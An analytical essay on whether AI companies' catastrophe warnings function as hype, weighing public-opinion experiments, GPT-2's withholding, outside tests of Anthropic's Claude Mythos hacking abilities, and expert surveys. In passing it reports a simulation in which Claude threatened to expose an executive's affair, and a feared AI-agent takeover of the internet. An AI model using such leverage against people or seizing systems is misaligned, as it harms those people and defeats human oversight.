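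The 0.42-point fall in May is the best evidence for the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed the corrected threshold. But the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The published figures for June imply a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May.

This is fairly strong evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people less worried about present harms. The researchers also don't seem to have wanted to vindicate the doomsayers. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Hoes announced the result on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom".

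Extinction may hold people's attention too weakly to compete with other concerns. Participants in every group thought AI was less likely to cause existential harm than present harm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise them in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children worked best. A company that wanted public pressure for new rules would therefore do better to talk about jobs than about extinction.

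The Zurich experiments have a weakness that favours their conclusion. The distraction claim is about what people forget to think about, but a questionnaire that asks them about biased algorithms reminds them of the subject. A harder test would let people choose which AI stories to read next, or ask them a week later to name the problems with AI that worry them. Hoes summarised the findings cautiously in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

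### Governments and funders

Critics who make the distraction claim often have legislators in mind rather than newspaper readers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out their argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In this reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
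- Companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- Politicians concentrate on laws for AI that does not exist yet.

The argument also assumes that these effects distract from the harm AI is doing now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They accept that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They also point out that in 2024 Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophic risk. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

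Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the moratorium letter of March 2023, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper's reasoning about investment is still sound, and the problem it identifies also makes launch-week warnings hard to interpret. The evidence about legislators is weaker. Interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT, so lawmakers could have spent more time on deepfakes than before but less than they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. The warnings failed to produce a law in California because Newsom vetoed the bill, but legislators had already spent months negotiating over it.

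Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, that the Zurich experiments tested the attention of individuals and left open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. A person can worry about extinction without worrying less about present harms, but a foundation with $10 million for AI projects that gives $4 million to research on extinction has only $6 million left for everything else. Whether the grant reduces funding for work on AI's present harms depends on where the $4 million would otherwise have gone, and it doesn't if the donors would have spent the money on pandemics.

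According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and insisted that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. This is some evidence that politicians can resist distraction, and that the Lords saw it as a real possibility.

### Does danger make AI look more capable?

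The advertising claim depends on people inferring that a dangerous model is powerful. That inference would be unusual for many technologies, because people who think a technology is risky tend to think it less beneficial. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, cites a growing number of findings that people often rate AI as both high-risk and highly beneficial. So the inference is possible, but people could hold both opinions without deriving either from the other.

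Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that their method could detect a change, they gave another group frightening material. The 97 people in this group read extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks and a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. They also read a real warning from an AI company, Anthropic's report on a simulation in which Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair.

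On five-point scales, these readers' rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Readers of neutral articles about language models became slightly more positive on both questions, which widened the gap between the groups to roughly half a point.

The frightening articles did not clearly make AI seem more capable. Hou and colleagues combined six questions about whether AI would match, replace or be preferable to human doctors, teachers and other experts. The average score was 0.20 both before and after the reading. They report a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio calculated from all the data, of 7 to 1 in favour of no meaningful change.

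A combined score could hide an effect if people came to see AI as both more competent and less welcome, but the answers to the separate questions were inconclusive. The share of people who thought AI would replace human experts rose by nine percentage points, consistent with the advertising claim. But it also rose by three or four points among readers of the neutral articles, and the share who expected AI to equal human doctors fell by four points. With fewer than 100 readers, these results are at most suggestive. The questions also concerned the distant future, whereas customers want to know what a product can do today.

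Extinction headlines did raise Hoes and Gilardi's capability ratings, but these may not be better evidence, because they measured AI's perceived capability to cause harm. People who have just read that AI might kill everyone could rate it higher on that without thinking it any better at writing software. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in their May experiment how powerful they thought AI was. The article itself does not discuss the answers, but the data are public, so anyone could check.

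### Trust, buying and investing

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people would buy an AI product, or invest in its maker, after being told the product was catastrophically dangerous. The nearest substitute, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), concerns environmental harm. Its 2,142 American participants received short texts on how AI helps or harms the environment, or no text at all.

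The text about environmental harm reduced people's stated intention to use AI in future by 9.3 points compared with the control group. It had no clear effect on whether they expected to buy a premium chatbot subscription. The estimated change was −4.1 points, and the published figures imply a confidence interval of about −11 to +3. The positive text, mostly about saving energy in buildings, raised interest in subscriptions by 8.0 points. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption".

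This result suggests that bad news about AI does not generally help to sell it. It is weaker evidence against the advertising claim itself, because customers cannot judge a model's ability from a data centre's electricity bill. An experiment to test that claim would have to use a danger that depends on the model's ability, such as hacking.

Warnings could also affect sales through trust. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people about handing everyday tasks to AI agents and found that those who trusted AI more had about 1.5 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee. Trust did not predict how much they would pay. The survey also does not show that losing trust would make anyone stop paying, because people who trust AI may differ from others in other ways. *Safety Nudges* (2026) added risk warnings to chatbot conversations and found that 45 users came to see the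 answers as less reliably correct, though their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed.

There is even less evidence about investment. *Beliefs about AI and Financial Markets* registers an experiment in surveys that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, ran in late 2024. Households and firms received information about AI's likely benefits, its potential risks or neither. The experiment could show whether information about risk changes financial expectations, but it concerns AI in general, not a company's warning about its own product.

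A warning might also attract investment by convincing people that powerful AI is close. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by Menon and Zhang that tested how American adults respond to reading about rapid progress in AI. Those who did predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner, but their economic outlook barely changed. Venture capitalists may react differently, since their job is to find companies that will transform the economy.

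### When warnings make other products more appealing

Under some conditions, warnings increase sales. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, showed people advertisements for products such as cigarettes and artificial sweetener, with or without a warning about side effects. The warning reduced purchases when people expected to receive the product soon. When they expected to wait, for instance three months for the cigarettes, those who had seen the warning bought more than those who had not.

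The researchers explained this with construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly. The details of a side effect then matter less, but the general impression that the advertiser was honest remains. On this explanation, the warning helps sales by making the seller seem trustworthy, even if nobody finds the danger itself attractive.

Someone who subscribes to a chatbot can use it within a minute, so these findings imply that a warning would reduce sales to ordinary customers. An investor may wait years for a return, and a large company may take months to choose a supplier. The findings therefore fit the investment claim and the idea that Anthropic profits from seeming candid better than the claim that warnings of danger sell subscriptions. We don't know whether delay softens warnings of an AI catastrophe in the same way, because a catastrophe would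 harm people who had never used the product, whereas a side effect harms only the buyer.

*Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (Bushman and Stack, 1996) found that warning labels made people more interested in watching violent television programmes. Labels that only described the content had less effect, which suggests that people reacted to being told what not to watch. A model that a company withholds as too dangerous might have a similar appeal. But hardly anyone could buy Mythos when Anthropic announced it, so any extra sales would have had to come from Anthropic's other products.

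### What has happened to public trust

Companies have warned the American public for years, and the public has not become more favorable toward AI. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) poll from October 2025 found that 48.6 percent of adults considered AI very or extremely risky for society. In a March 2026 NBC poll, 57 percent of respondents said the risks outweighed the benefits, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes.

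Both articles partly blame the companies' warnings for people's dislike of AI. Amodei disagrees, and wrote in a post on X that people dislike AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as curing diseases. The polls can't show which explanation is right, because the same people have also read about cheating students, lost jobs and the electricity that data centres consume. Distrust also doesn't necessarily drive customers away. Quinnipiac found that use of AI kept rising while opinions of it got worse, so many people evidently use something they think is bad for society, though some may use only the free version.

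If warnings helped a particular brand, we would expect to see the benefit at Anthropic, which issues the most. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. Only 7 percent used Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT and 25 percent for Google's Gemini. People who used both Claude and a rival ranked Claude more trustworthy in every comparison. But Claude also had by far the largest gap between its users' ratings and everyone else's.

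Zou concludes that trust comes from using an assistant rather than from its reputation. This weighs against the idea that warnings have built Anthropic a trusted brand, because people who don't use Claude know the company mainly by reputation. But people who already trusted Anthropic may have been more likely to try Claude, which would produce the same gap in trust between users and non-users even if using Claude didn't increase trust. Consumers are also not Anthropic's main market. Gioino argues that talk of catastrophic risk reassures engineers, investors and corporate buyers, who take it as a sign of diligence, but puts off the general public. She offers no data on corporate buyers, but her argument would explain how Anthropic can be so successful with so few consumers.

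People will pay for protection from some dangers. In Zou's survey, users placed the highest value, $11.20 a month, on a guarantee that no human would read their conversations. A company could profit by making customers worry about privacy and then selling them that guarantee. It is harder to see how a Claude subscription would protect the subscriber from a rogue AI, so warnings about that danger seem harder to profit from in the same way.

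Anthropic has nevertheless used danger in an advertisement. Gioino describes a television commercial, "There's hope in hard questions", that showed a burning house, facial recognition cameras and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Altman said he had taken it for satire. A company doesn't usually pay for a commercial that it expects to hurt its business, so this is better evidence about Anthropic's intentions than any opinion poll. It supports the version of the hype hypothesis in which Anthropic presents itself as the careful company in a dangerous field, though it doesn't show that the commercial worked.

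### The missing experiment

To test whether warnings of danger help sell AI, researchers need to vary what people are told about its danger separately from what they are told about its abilities. They could describe the same fictional assistant to four groups, with or without evidence of its abilities, and with or without a warning that such a model could cause a catastrophe.

| Average price people would pay per month | Abilities not described | Abilities described |
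|---|---|---|
| No warning | $10 | $16 |
| Warning | $13 | $15 |

Here the warning adds $3 when people know nothing else about the model and subtracts $1 when they already know what it can do. This is the pattern to expect if people treat danger as a sign of ability, since such a sign is useful only to someone who lacks better information. If the warning added $3 in both cases, a better explanation would be that it made the company seem honest or the product exciting. A lower price in both cases would be evidence against the claim that warnings work as advertising.

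People often exaggerate what they would pay when no money is involved. Researchers could give each participant $30 and ask for the most she would pay for a month's subscription. A computer then draws a price at random, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than the one she named. She gains nothing by misstating her limit, because her answer determines whether she buys but not what she pays. For the investment claim, participants could divide $100 between shares in the lab and a fund that follows the whole market, and keep whatever they chose.

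The experiment would have to be large. Suppose a warning changes what people will pay by 0.1 standard deviations. If prices vary between people with a standard deviation of $15, that is $1.50 a month. At the usual significance level and 80 percent power, a comparison of two groups needs

people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The more interesting result is the interaction, which is the difference between the warning's effect in one column and its effect in the other. Its estimate combines the noise from all four groups, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting an interaction of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 3,140 people in each group, or 12,560 in total, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments. Detecting an interaction half as large would take four times as many people.

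Hou and colleagues budgeted $16.50 an hour per participant. At that rate, a ten-minute version with 12,560 people would cost about $35,000, plus the cost of the subscriptions and shares. The researchers should also run the experiment with people who choose software for large companies, and repeat the questions after a few weeks in case the warning's effect changes over time, as Steinhart and colleagues would predict.

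AI companies may already have some of the answers. Advertisers commonly test commercials on sample audiences before buying airtime, and software companies routinely show visitors different versions of a web page to see which sells more. If Anthropic tested its burning house image against a more cheerful one, the results would show how one audience responded to a depiction of danger. The company's decision after seeing those results would also be direct evidence of its motive.

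## Checking specific warnings against later evidence

Calling a warning hype normally implies that it was exaggerated, and anyone can check for exaggeration if the company was specific enough. Experiments on audiences can't show it, because people may react to an exaggerated warning exactly as they would to an accurate one. Critics have a better case if outside tests repeatedly find less than a company claimed. If the tests find roughly what it claimed, the company had an ordinary reason to give the warning.

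### How to score a warning

A researcher should start from the company's exact words and their date, because people often overstate warnings when they repeat them, for example by changing "could" to "will". She should then decide what would confirm or refute the claim, preferably before looking at any results. The measurement should come from someone who neither makes the product nor competes with it. Finally, she should judge the claim by what the company could have known at the time, since a warning can be reasonable even if the harm never occurs.

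Claims about what a model can do are the easiest to score, because testers can have the model attempt the task. Predictions of harm are harder to score, because harm also depends on whether criminals use the model and whether anyone stops them. If people take precautions because of a warning, they may also prevent the harm it predicted.

A poor score isn't proof of salesmanship, since frightened people exaggerate too.

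### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would not release the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or produce spam and faked or abusive social media posts. It also withheld the training code and data, but released a version of the model about 8 percent of the size. Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, were among the announcement's seven authors.

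OpenAI's announcement was more modest than its reputation suggests. The company wrote that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also mentioned that it was hiring, which slightly supports the claim that warnings help with recruitment.

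OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 in May and gave some outside researchers the full model to study. In August, after releasing a version about half the full size, OpenAI (2019) said that malicious use of that version could still change its plan to release the rest. It had therefore named in advance a result that would have supported its warning, but when it released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. MIT Technology Review reported that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni doubted that the fanfare was justified.

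The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that the warning was exaggerated. The public did not have the full model for most of those nine months, so we would also expect little misuse if withholding it had worked. Machine-written spam is hard to recognise, and OpenAI found that larger models' output was harder to detect. The company admitted it could not be aware of every threat.

To illustrate with invented numbers, the probability of seeing no misuse might be 0.95 if GPT-2 was harmless and 0.7 if it was dangerous. The likelihood ratio for "dangerous" is then 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. Seeing no misuse would therefore lower a 50 percent probability that GPT-2 was dangerous only to 42 percent, although critics often treat the case as settled.

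The spread of machine-written text from later chatbots supports OpenAI's general point about where the technology was heading, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 itself was worth withholding. Defenders of OpenAI sometimes cite that spread to argue that the company was right all along.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Seven years later, Amodei's own company withheld a model. Its announcement of 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), contained several claims that outsiders could check:

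- Claude Mythos Preview was a "leap" in both finding software flaws and exploiting them.
- It had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.
- Other developers would soon have models with similar abilities.
- The consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also described a few flaws that the people who maintain the affected open-source software had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an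 attacker crash any machine running it.

The press reaction was large and mostly alarmed. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* called the launch a "striking and mostly unsettling moment". Sceptics objected that they had to rely on Anthropic's own account. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted a comment that the report "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Altman mocked the launch as marketing. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had published an explainer video within days of the launch, later wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

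Anthropic offered outsiders one way to check its claims later. For unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from a written description. Changing one letter of the description changes the string, so when Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. A match would show that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

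### Outside tests of the model

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model soon after the announcement. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

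The most thorough review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

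People disagreed early on partly because they had tested different versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was only about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much better. In its first report, AISI said the model could not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. Epoch AI notes that the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it.

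These benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, meaning the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence about finding flaws is much less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. This may be weaker support for Anthropic than it looks, because Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw in code someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in millions of lines.

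Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", but that its advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

Anthropic's staff say the model's ability to develop exploits worried them most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the company's primary reasons for restricting the model. So the best-supported claim also mattered most to the decision. However, this account came six weeks after the launch. The April announcement had given at least as much prominence to the thousands of flaws the model had found. That claim made a better headline but has held up less well.

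### The argument over fixes

By November the dispute had moved from the model to the project. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) noted that Anthropic reported 37,966 findings but marked only 217, or 0.6 percent, as fixed in its public ledger. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checked these figures against Anthropic's dashboard, which counted 629 flaws as patched on the same date. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whereas VulnCheck counted those marked as fixed in the ledger.

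| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | – |
| Early September | – | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and the September figures from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). VulnCheck, where Patrick Garrity works, emphasized that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months. The dashboard gained 208 fixes over the same period. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6 percent in May to 12 percent in November, even though more than two-thirds of the reports had gone out since May.

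Using all 37,966 candidates as the denominator also favors the critics, because most of the candidates are unchecked. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 of those, or 94.2 percent, which Anthropic (2026) calls its true positive rate. That rate makes the company look better because, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

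Glasswing's purpose was to repair software, so it is fair to criticize it for a low number of fixes. But that number is little evidence of whether the warning was exaggerated, since an unpatched flaw is still a flaw, and if anything a more dangerous one. The severity ratings are a better test. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high and maintainers 51.3 percent, according to Garrity. If the maintainers' share applied to all 6,009 confirmed flaws, about 3,100 would be serious. "Thousands" would then be true by November, but we can't tell from this whether it was already true in April. Anthropic also seems to have relied on a rater that overstates danger.

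Maintainers have had mixed experiences. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, found in May that only one of five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he later received 45 more reports, and that 19 of the 34 he had examined described no vulnerability. Curl is a hard test because experts and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly.

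VulnCheck also credits Anthropic with only 442 of the 93,450 vulnerabilities published in the standard public catalogue by 9 November, or about 0.5 percent, and found that attackers had used two of the 442. But a company that uses Mythos to repair its own products may take the credit itself or publish nothing. Anthropic said in May that one partner, Palo Alto Networks, had issued over five times as many patches as usual. Attackers should also seldom get to use a flaw that defenders find first and report privately. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it too has a commercial interest in this argument.

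Anthropic's prediction that similar abilities would spread has held up so far, with GPT-5.5 arriving within weeks. Its warning of severe consequences is harder to check. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, mentions the large cyberattacks of autumn 2026 but doesn't connect them to AI, so the article doesn't confirm the warning. A year without severe consequences wouldn't refute it either, because Anthropic wrote only that they "could be severe".

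### Forecasts of lost jobs

Forecasts of job losses look easier to check, because governments publish employment figures every month. In 2025, Amodei forecast that up to half of entry-level office jobs might disappear within one to five years. The number of these jobs had not halved by the end of 2026, so the fastest version of the forecast was wrong, but the slowest version runs until 2030.

If half the jobs disappeared at a steady rate over five years, about 15 percent would be gone after eighteen months, a fall that should be visible in employment data for young office workers. If the data show no such fall, the forecast looks less likely but could still come true, because companies may take years to reorganise around a new technology and then cut jobs quickly. The forecast is also hard to refute because it was for "up to" half the jobs, so even a loss of 5 percent would be consistent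 with it.

The overall unemployment rate is a poor way to check this forecast. Entry-level office workers are a small part of the workforce, and a company can reduce their number by hiring fewer graduates without dismissing anyone. Counts of layoffs that employers attribute to AI may also mislead, because blaming AI adoption would sound better to shareholders than admitting to overhiring. A fairer test would compare entry-level jobs that AI can largely do with entry-level jobs that it can't, in the same industries and years, so that a recession or high interest rates would affect both groups.

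Altman's statements about jobs are even harder to score. He first predicted huge losses and later a net gain, but he gave no number or deadline for either, and both could be true. His change of tone may be evidence about his incentives, but employment data can't show which statement was exaggerated.

### Why nobody can score a warning of extinction

Researchers usually judge forecasters on many forecasts at once. If someone gives a 10 percent chance to each of fifty events, about five should happen. Human extinction is a single event, and nobody would be left to score the forecast if it happened, so anyone who scores a warning of extinction will find that it has not come true.

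Waiting to see what happens doesn't help much either. Suppose Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade is exactly 10 percent, and a sceptic's is 1 percent. The probability that humanity survives the decade is then 0.90 on Hubinger's view and 0.99 on the sceptic's, a likelihood ratio of 0.91. If humanity does survive, someone who initially thought the two views equally likely would still give Hubinger's a 48 percent chance of being right.

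People can score the steps that are supposed to lead there. Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet by September 2027, and security researchers would notice such a takeover. If nothing like it appears by then, he will have been too alarmed about the timing, unless new safeguards prevented it. His broader fear of losing control of AI could still be right.

### Accurate warnings can sell too

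The warning about Mythos has the best outside support, and the model also brought Anthropic business. After the free credits ran out, Glasswing participants could keep using it for $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which offers security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, and said Glasswing's members would move to one of those tiers. A bank that believed the warning had a good reason to want the model, since attackers might soon have something like it.

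Altman could be right that the launch was effective marketing even though the model's hacking ability was real. The outside tests undermine the suggestion that Anthropic had made the ability up. They can't show whether Anthropic would have publicised a danger as prominently if the remedy had been a competitor's product.

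## Comparing people who have a stake with people who do not

Researchers cannot observe what Anthropic would say about AI risk if it had nothing to sell, but they can compare AI companies with the many people who know a lot about AI and earn nothing from an AI company. If money drives the warnings, these people should warn less than the companies do, and the companies' leaders should have started warning only once they could profit from it.

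Alexander's October 2026 essay against the idea of a corporate plot relies mainly on these two predictions. His evidence about the leaders is good, particularly for Amodei, but his evidence about outside experts is weaker than he suggests. Neither explains why a company publicises a danger its leaders already believed in.

### Before they had companies

On 27 October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei discussed strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and other people worried about superintelligence. The record of that conversation is 62 pages long. In July 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the lab's safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which developers neglect safety, and hoped to make them cooperate. His September 2026 call for a coordinated slowdown is recognisably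 the same idea. It is very hard to believe that he made up the danger to sell Claude.

DeepMind's founders already had a company when they showed concern about AI risk, but doing so could have cost them money. According to a passage from Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, reprinted in Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, they refused to sell the lab without a guarantee that an independent ethics board would oversee its most advanced AI. Zuckerberg balked at this condition, and Google bought the company in 2014.

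Altman's record is less convincing. In a February 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. OpenAI did not exist yet, but Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and by May he was emailing Musk about creating an AI lab. Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014, so a suspicious reader could suppose that Altman wrote the post partly to appeal to a rich sympathiser. That is only a guess, but Altman may already have wanted to found an AI lab when he wrote it.

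Early belief also can't explain why the same people gave stronger warnings in some years than in others. In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. When an interviewer asked for his current figure in November 2024, he avoided giving one and said that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". Less than two years later he published his case for slowing down. In January 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but he didn't mention extinction when senators asked him a similar question under oath that May.

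If their beliefs hardly changed in those years, something else explains how strongly they expressed them. One possibility is commercial advantage, but Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in the same month that Amodei was playing down the need for caution, which doesn't fit well with the claim that alarm attracts investors. Another possibility is the technology itself, since by 2026 AI had begun to speed up its own development, and Amodei gave this as a reason for his appeal.

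Investors could also profit from sincere beliefs by choosing who gets to run a company. Suppose 1,000 people want to found an AI lab, and 200 of them are deeply worried about AI. If investors fund 5 percent of the worried founders and 1 percent of the others, they fund ten worried founders and eight unworried ones. More than half the funded labs have worried leaders, although only a fifth of the applicants were worried. All ten could have written alarming essays before founding their companies, so such essays can't rule this explanation out. To test it, researchers would have to compare founders who raised money with similar founders who failed to.

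### What researchers say when someone asks them

Alexander's main evidence about outsiders is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A respondent could therefore give a high figure while expecting humanity to survive but lose power. About 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

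Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led this survey four times with nearly identical questions. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. The "over half" figure may therefore reflect one wording as much as a real increase in concern. On one version of the 2023 question, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, because a minority with very high estimates raised the mean.

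The most common objection to the survey is that worried people are more likely to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large such an effect can be. It reports that people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard were asked a slightly altered version of the same question beforehand, and their median answer was about 50 percent.

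Grace wrote to around 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15 percent of those she reached replied. Suppose half of the replies put the risk at 10 percent or more, but researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the others. They would make up only a third of the researchers she contacted. That would still be a lot of people with no commercial stake, but too few to support Alexander's claim of "over half".

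In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives reasons to think the bias is smaller than that. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of people who answered one question finished the survey. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about AI risk, and their median was also 5 percent. This is good evidence against bias, but it makes the figure less convincing as expert judgement, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same median answer.

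Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his view that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. A rival survey by University College London mostly avoided that problem by asking people to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the respondents came from more than 90 countries. Only 3 percent prioritized existential risk. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent of the more than 4,200 researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9 percent saw more risks.

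AI Impacts points out that only 4 percent of the people UCL contacted replied. But even if both surveys were representative, their results could both be true. A researcher might think AI will probably do more good than harm, still give catastrophe a 5 percent chance, and worry most about misinformation because she sees it every day.

The open question is the better test of the hype hypothesis, because the accusation is about what people choose to say. Most of these researchers did not bring up extinction until they were asked about it, whereas Amodei writes long essays on the subject. We would expect roughly this pattern if having a company to promote made people warn more, but also if the labs had attracted the people who worried most, or if academics knew less about the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure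 to the basic concepts of AI safety.

Both surveys date from 2024 or earlier, and opinion may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can want a slowdown for many reasons, but this result fits Alexander's account better than the UCL result did.

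### Insiders and outsiders side by side

None of these figures establishes Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, which would require a direct comparison. In the 2023 survey, the medians for researchers in industry and academia were both at least 5 percent, but they could still be far apart, and "industry" covers far more than the frontier labs.

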